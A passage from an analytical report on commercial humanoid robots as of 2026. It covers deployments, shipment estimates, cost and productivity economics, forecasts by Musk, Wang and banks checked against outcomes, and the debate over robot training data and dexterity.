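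According to Humanoid.guide, Agility says its Digit robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours in total across nine customer sites. That is about 50 times the running time of the BMW pilot, but only about as many hours as 32 full-time employees work in a year, so the whole business was still small by mid-2026.

Customers such as GXO and Toyota rent Agility's robots under a model called robots-as-a-service. They pay a recurring fee that covers the machine, its software and support, so they avoid a large purchase and Agility bears much of the risk of breakdowns. A contract can therefore benefit the customer while losing money for Agility.

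The published costs come from Agility, which has an interest in making them look low. In 2023 its then chief executive, Damion Shelton, estimated that Digit cost $10 to $12 an hour to run, based on the robot's price and expected lifetime. He thought mass production could reduce this to $2 to $3 an hour, plus software costs. The company has also told customers that the robot would pay for itself within two years if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. All these figures depend on how long a robot lasts, how many hours a day it works and how much it does in an hour.

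### Apptronik, 1X and Tesla

Apptronik announced pilots of Apollo with Mercedes-Benz and GXO in 2024, and with the electronics manufacturer Jabil in 2025. Jabil also agreed to manufacture Apollo, and planned to have newly built robots do simple jobs such as sorting and moving parts in its own factories. These agreements show that large companies wanted to test the robot, but not how much work it did.

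In December 2025, 1X agreed to make up to 10,000 NEO robots available to companies owned by 1X investor EQT between 2026 and 2030. This figure, 1X's best known, is a limit on future orders, not a count of deliveries.

Tesla can put Optimus in its own car plants without having to persuade anyone to buy it, and its engineers are close by when something breaks. But Elon Musk told investors on 28 January 2026 that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way". Humanoid.guide reports that the robots were there mainly so that Tesla could learn from them. It traces claims of 50,000 Optimus robots, or of a thousand on Tesla's production lines, to sources outside the company. As of July 2026, Tesla had never published a production count.

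Tesla began producing Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California, in October 2026, before it had finished work on the robot's hands, durability and AI. The factory's eventual target capacity is a million robots a year. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said he did not expect a useful Optimus to be made at scale until around the end of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). The start of production does not show how the robots are used, so the January statement remains the clearest evidence of that.

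Adcock claimed in November 2026 that Figure had "well over a thousand" robots on its own campus, where 700 to 800 people work, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). If so, Figure had far more robots on its campus than anyone has documented at its customers' sites. Robots on the campus can collect training data and reveal faults, but they aren't evidence of demand, so they need to be counted separately from robots at customers' sites.

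### How many robots shipped, and what buyers did with them

The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. Counterpoint, another research firm, put the number of installations at about 16,000, more than 80% of them in China.

| | Omdia | Counterpoint |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 5,200 | about 5,000 |
| Unitree | about 4,200 | about 4,300 |
| All other makers | about 3,600 | about 6,700 |
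| Total | about 13,000 | about 16,000 |

(The Counterpoint rows for individual makers apply its rounded market shares to its total.)

The two firms nearly agree about the leaders, so the gap comes from their counts of other makers. Part of the gap exists because a count of installations can include robots that were never shipped to a buyer. Counterpoint credits Tesla with about 5% of installations, or some 800 robots, although Tesla was using its robots itself and had not sold any. Smaller makers are also harder to count, because many are private companies that don't publish sales.

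Both firms may have undercounted Unitree, which reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. That figure excludes wheeled robots, so a broader definition of "humanoid" can't explain the difference. The estimates show that the industry was selling robots in the low tens of thousands a year, but they aren't precise enough to rank companies with similar sales.

Manufacturing and logistics together received less than a fifth of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. According to Unitree's accounts, manufacturing and inspection brought in 2.64% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, while research and education brought in nearly three-quarters.

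One percentage covers shipments across the industry, including companies that specialise in factory robots, and the other covers the revenue of a single company whose products suit laboratories. They therefore don't show that factory use grew from 3% to nearly 20%. Unitree's G1 starts at around $16,000, about a tenth of the price of a full-size Western humanoid, so a university can afford one for experiments even if it never does commercial work.

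Even the industrial share probably overstates productive work. Some of the largest Chinese orders in 2025 came from data-collection centres, where people teleoperate robots in imitation workplaces to record training data. UBTech, a Shenzhen company that makes humanoids for factories, won several such contracts. The sales are real, and the recordings may improve later robots. But demand from the centres could fall once they have enough robots, whereas a factory that saves money with its first humanoids has a reason to buy more.

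### From pilot to deployment

Customers use a pilot to find out whether a robot can do the job at all, usually with the maker's engineers there to help. A successful pilot may still not lead to a deployment, because the robot then has to be worth its cost on an ordinary day.

BMW assesses a robot on paper, then tests it on BMW tasks in the maker's laboratory, then tries it briefly in a plant, and only then begins a pilot. By December 2025, its Leipzig plant had reached the plant-trial stage with AEON, a wheeled robot with a human-like upper body from the Swiss-based company Hexagon Robotics. BMW planned another test for April 2026 and a pilot from that summer, in battery assembly and component manufacturing. Half a year or more can therefore pass between a robot's first day in a factory and the start of the pilot, and any large order would come later still.

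Speed is one of the main obstacles. UBTech has estimated that its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. UBTech has an incentive to present its robot favourably, so this low figure is more credible than a high one would be, but it is still a company estimate for selected tasks and can't be applied to a whole factory. In August 2026, a Carscoops headline still read *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

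A robot that is slower than a human worker can make up some of the difference by working longer. At 50% of a worker's hourly output, it needs 16 hours to match an eight-hour shift. At 30%, it would need almost 27 hours, so it couldn't match one worker's daily output even if it never stopped. Long hours also help only if there is work to do at night, and a robot that feeds a welding line has to stop when the line does.

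Low output also raises the cost of a robot's work. Suppose a robot costs $12 an hour, the upper end of Agility's 2023 estimate, and works half as fast as a person. Work that takes a person an hour then costs $24, which is less than Agility's $30 benchmark for labour. At 30% of human speed, it costs $40. This example combines one company's cost with another's productivity, so it's only an illustration, but it shows that a robot with a low hourly cost can still be more expensive than a person.

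Human intervention adds to the cost. If a technician earning $40 an hour looks after four robots, each robot costs another $10 an hour, nearly doubling the $12. If the technician can look after 40, the extra cost is $1 an hour per robot. A buyer would therefore learn more from the number of interventions per shift, which Figure has not published for BMW, than from the number of parts loaded.

Safety rules can remove much of the benefit of a humanoid's shape, which is meant to let it use human workplaces as they are. When a person gets too close to an ordinary industrial robot, the simplest protection is to cut the power, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall, possibly onto the person. Standards bodies have therefore started work on rules for robots that must keep moving to stay upright. In its early deployments, Agility kept people out of the area where its Digit robot worked.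 If a customer has to fence off a humanoid, a fixed arm or a wheeled robot may do the same job for less.

Customers see data on the robots' speed, breakdowns and upkeep that outsiders rarely do, so their later orders are the best public evidence of whether the robots are worth having. Toyota's decision to rent Digit after a year of testing is better evidence than any total Agility has announced. BMW's second project with Figure is weaker evidence, because it involves a different job and began with another trial. An order from Toyota or BMW for many more robots to do a job its robots already do would be stronger evidence.

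## Forecasts compared with what happened

Elon Musk has given dates for Optimus since he announced it in August 2021, and enough have passed to check his forecasts.

| Date of statement | Musk's target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | a prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed prototypes in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | ready for production in 2023 | production began in October 2026 |
| June 2024 | limited production in 2025, with over 1,000 robots in Tesla's factories | no material use in the factories as of January 2026 |
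| June 2024 | possible production for other companies in 2026 | no outside deliveries; target moved to late 2027 |
| January 2025 | thousands at work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025 | no material use, as above |
| April 2026 | production to start in late July or August | about two months late |
| October 2026 | deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | still open |

Musk met the first target and missed every later one that has come due. The January 2025 prediction, which appears in Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), is the oddest because he raised his forecast for factory robots from over 1,000 to thousands while keeping a deadline less than a year away.

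Still, the projected wait has shortened. Musk's forecasts put sales to other companies up to 30 months away in June 2024 and about 14 months away in October 2026, so the wait fell by 16 months over a period of 28 months. If that rate continued, the first outside deliveries would come in late 2028. Two forecasts are a weak basis for a trend, but late 2028 is probably a better guess than Musk's date.

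The remaining work also makes a delay likely. Musk said that the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and he wants to be sure that the whole robot doesn't wear out after a month (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Some of this is research, which is hard to schedule.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has made vaguer forecasts about a "ChatGPT moment", when AI would make robots broadly useful. Huxiu (虎嗅网) collected his estimates. In August 2025 he thought it would take one to three years if things went smoothly. On 20 August 2026, the day after Unitree's shares began trading, he said two to three years at best and five to ten at worst. On 12 October he said it might come within a year or two, and on 22 October he returned to one to three years.

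Fourteen months later, Wang's forecast window had moved back by the same amount. No one can tell whether his forecast was wrong, because he hasn't defined what would count as the moment he predicted. He has been clearer about the obstacle, saying that large models can plan and navigate but can't yet handle a robot's physical contact with objects.

### Market forecasts for 2030 to 2050

Banks and research firms have made much longer-range forecasts. Interesting Engineering compares several of them, and Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) adds a consultancy's estimate.

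| Firm | Forecast | Year | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarketsandMarkets | $15.3 billion | 2030 | 39% growth a year from $2.9 billion in 2025 |
| Goldman Sachs (January 2024) | $38 billion; 1.4 million robots sold that year | 2035 | better AI models; materials about 40% cheaper |
| Roland Berger, baseline | $300 billion; 10 million sold that year | 2035 | $20,000–30,000 for an advanced robot |
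| Roland Berger, optimistic | $750 billion; 30 million sold that year | 2035 | same price, faster adoption |
| Morgan Stanley | $5 trillion; a billion robots in use | 2050 | includes supply chains and services; cost per robot falls from $200,000 to $50,000 |
| Citigroup | $7 trillion | 2050 | industrial buyers recover their costs in as little as 36 weeks |

For 2035, Roland Berger's baseline is about eight times Goldman's forecast, and its optimistic case is about 20 times. The gap comes almost entirely from how many robots each expects people to buy, since the prices are similar. Dividing Goldman's market forecast by its unit forecast gives about $27,000 per robot, although Interesting Engineering reports a far higher figure. Roland Berger's baseline works out at $30,000.

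Most of these forecasts can't be scored until 2035 or 2050, but sales growth can already be compared with the pace they require. Starting from about 13,000 robots in 2025, the low end of the published estimates, sales would have to grow 60% a year to reach Goldman's number and 94% a year to reach Roland Berger's baseline. Shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures quoted in 凤凰网's *“不想打工”的人形机器人，在仓库里吃灰* (2026; roughly, "Humanoid robots that 'don't want a job' gather dust in the warehouse"). That is faster than either forecast requires, but sales often grow quickly from a small base, and laboratories and entertainers can't absorb ten million robots a year. The first real test is 2030, when Roland Berger's baseline has a million robots sold for $40 billion, over twice the MarketsandMarkets figure.

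The MarketsandMarkets forecast starts from sales of $2.9 billion in 2025, which looks wrong. Divided by 13,000 robots, that would be about $225,000 each. Unitree, one of the two biggest sellers, charged an average of 166,400 yuan, or roughly $23,000. Either the firm counts much more than robots, or the market was much smaller than it estimated.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Some sceptical forecasts were also wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find a product that customers wanted. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Figure raised $675 million in 2024 and a larger round in 2025, but investment in other companies rose even faster than the total, from about $0.7 billion to $2 billion.

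State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that the forecasters had expected investors to wait for evidence of demand. Instead, investors were paying for the chance that AI would make the robots useful later. The forecasters' prediction was about investment, and they marked it as a miss, though they may still be right about demand.

Prices have also fallen faster than Morgan Stanley assumed. The bank forecasts that the cost of a humanoid will fall to $50,000 by 2050, but Unitree's average selling price was already less than half that in 2025, down from 593,400 yuan in 2023. Part of the drop comes from selling smaller, simpler models, so full-size factory robots haven't fallen in price as much.

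Running improved the fastest. At Beijing's first humanoid half marathon, in April 2025, the winning robot took about two hours and 40 minutes. A year later, according to 凤凰网, a robot called Lightning finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. The best time for 100 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games fell from 21.50 seconds in 2025 to 9.32 in August 2026, below Usain Bolt's record of 9.58.

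These are the best results from prepared courses. At the same games, some robots stood still after the starting gun and others fell on the bends. Even as a best result, 9.32 seconds is remarkable, and anyone who judged robots in general by their running would expect useful household robots very soon.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist, says robots' hands lag so far behind their legs because handling objects is harder to simulate than running. Engineers can train a robot to run in simulation, where practice is easy. Handling objects depends on friction, slight bending and the exact point of contact, which simulators get wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Robots therefore need recordings from the real world, and few exist.

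Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, measures the shortage of robot training data in years. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. (At 250 words a minute, day and night, that is about 13 trillion words.) The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of video with matching motor commands and had taken just under a year to collect. He concludes that, at that rate, collecting as much data for a robot as ChatGPT has would take 100,000 years.

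The last step assumes, for illustration, that nobody ever collects data faster, but people already do. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI gathered over 100,000 hours of robotics data in a year, or about 11 years' worth. The time needed to close the gap depends far more on the growth rate than on the gap's size. At a steady 11 years' worth of data per year, it would take almost 9,000 years, but if the amount collected doubled every year, it would take about 13.

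How much data a robot needs is also unclear. Goldberg expects it to need more than a chatbot does. But robot models build on networks pretrained on internet data, and Physical Intelligence needed data from only about 100 homes for its model to work in new ones. The variety of the data seems to matter more than the number of hours. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has 22 years of data from sorting over 100 million parcels, but it has produced sorting and stacking machines rather than a general-purpose robot.

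*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a blog post replying to Goldberg's talk on the subject, works through the ways to speed things up:

- It sets a target of 2 trillion useful tokens, the units in which language models process data, and assumes that a robot records ten a second.
- One robot would need over 6,000 years of nonstop work, which the post raises to 70,000 to allow for idle and repetitive time.
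- A fleet of 1,000 robots cuts this to 70 years.
- Ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data bring it down to 0.7 years.

The post's final step mistakenly divides by ten twice, as if the two sources multiplied each other. One year of robot data plus ten of simulation and ten of video makes 21 years of data, so the answer should be 70 divided by 21, or 3.3 years. The correction doesn't change the post's conclusion that a billion-dollar project could do it in a few years. That conclusion depends much more on the assumption that an hour of video or simulation is as good as an hour on a robot than on this arithmetic.

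Goldberg doubts that video of people can replace robot data, because exact finger movements are very hard to recover from a flat picture. The best evidence against him is Figure's test in 30 homes, where pretraining on human activity raised the success rate from 8% to 56%. This shows that human data helps, but not that it can replace robot data.

Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in what it calls an Optimus Academy. 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (roughly, "Tesla reveals Optimus timetable"), reports that the robots will first learn from human data, then practise in simulation and in the real world. Recording 100,000 years of data would take five years with 20,000 robots working around the clock, or 20 years with 10,000 robots working half the time.

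This is the strongest reply to Goldberg on volume alone. But Tesla must build thousands of robots with durable hands before it finds out whether the practice works. More practice doesn't always help, either, since the supermarket robot described earlier got worse after its second round.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable at one narrow job, selling them, and letting them collect data while they work. He accepts that learning from data will eventually prevail. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said robot surgeons and butlers would not arrive in two years, five years "or even 10 years".

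### Whether robots can learn dexterity without touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner and has built humanoids since 1992, thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticizes the plan to train robots on video of people's hands. Figure and Tesla had both adopted this plan by September 2025.

Brooks argues that speech recognition and image labelling succeeded because engineers had spent decades learning how to record sound and pictures and keep the parts that matter to people. Nobody has done this for touch. Each human fingertip has about 1,000 pressure receptors, and video records nothing from them. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's lab in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were numbed, she fumbled, dropped matches,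 and took about four times as long.

But she did light the match. She could still see it and feel the rest of her hand, so the experiment suggests that losing fingertip touch makes a person slow and clumsy but not helpless. Brooks could fairly reply that she had learned to handle matches with a working sense of touch, while a robot that learns from video never has one. The experiment can't show whether that difference matters.

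The evidence from robots has moved somewhat against Brooks. To show how far robots had to go, he pointed to the "Robot Olympics", a set of challenges designed by someone who works with him. Physical Intelligence's robots, which have no sense of touch, later succeeded at these challenges about half the time. The household chores done by Figure's robots are weaker evidence against him, because a robot can fold a towel or pick up a toy even if its fingers are a centimetre out of place. Taking a single match from a full box would be a better test.

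### Brooks's scorecard

Unlike most forecasters, Brooks publishes his own results. In January 2018 he made a list of dated predictions, many in the form "no earlier than", and he has scored them every year since. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would be able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and no robot in use would be able to carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. In mid-2026, he marked both predictions as correct 18 months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, because nobody had shown even a convincing demonstration.

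Brooks will almost certainly be right about both predictions. But a "no earlier than 2028" prediction is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029, in 2090 or never, so it can't show that he was too optimistic, which he says he often was. His prediction that dexterous hands will become generally available between 2030 and 2040 is riskier and more informative, because it will be wrong if they arrive either before 2030 or after 2040.

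Brooks's newest forecast is much harder to prove wrong. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects the dexterity of robots in use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He allows that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, and he judges the outcome himself. He also expects companies to keep using the word "humanoid" for robots with wheels and grippers. Counterpoint's shipment figures already include wheeled and half-size machines, so a bank's forecast for humanoids could come true even if few of the robots counted can walk.

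The same scorecard overstates the case against humanoids in places. It lists a lack of any demonstrated practical work among their failings, although Digit was already working in GXO's warehouse. On the optimistic side, Brooks cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million homes, as many robots as Morgan Stanley expects worldwide in 2035. The forecast is specific enough to check, and it will very probably be wrong.

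### What forecasters stand to gain

Musk and Wang run companies whose shares are worth more if investors expect useful robots soon. Banks can earn fees when robot makers go public, and Roland Berger advises companies on entering new markets. The sceptics have businesses too. Goldberg's company, Ambi, follows the approach he recommends. Brooks's company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that venture capitalists asked why it needed money when humanoids would soon take over the work.

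A person's financial interest in a forecast doesn't show whether it is right, and people don't always say what suits them. Wang gave his most cautious estimate the day after his company's shares soared. Musk keeps bringing up the problem of the hands, though he has reason to play it down. In December 2025, when Agility already had paying customers, its chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told The Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.
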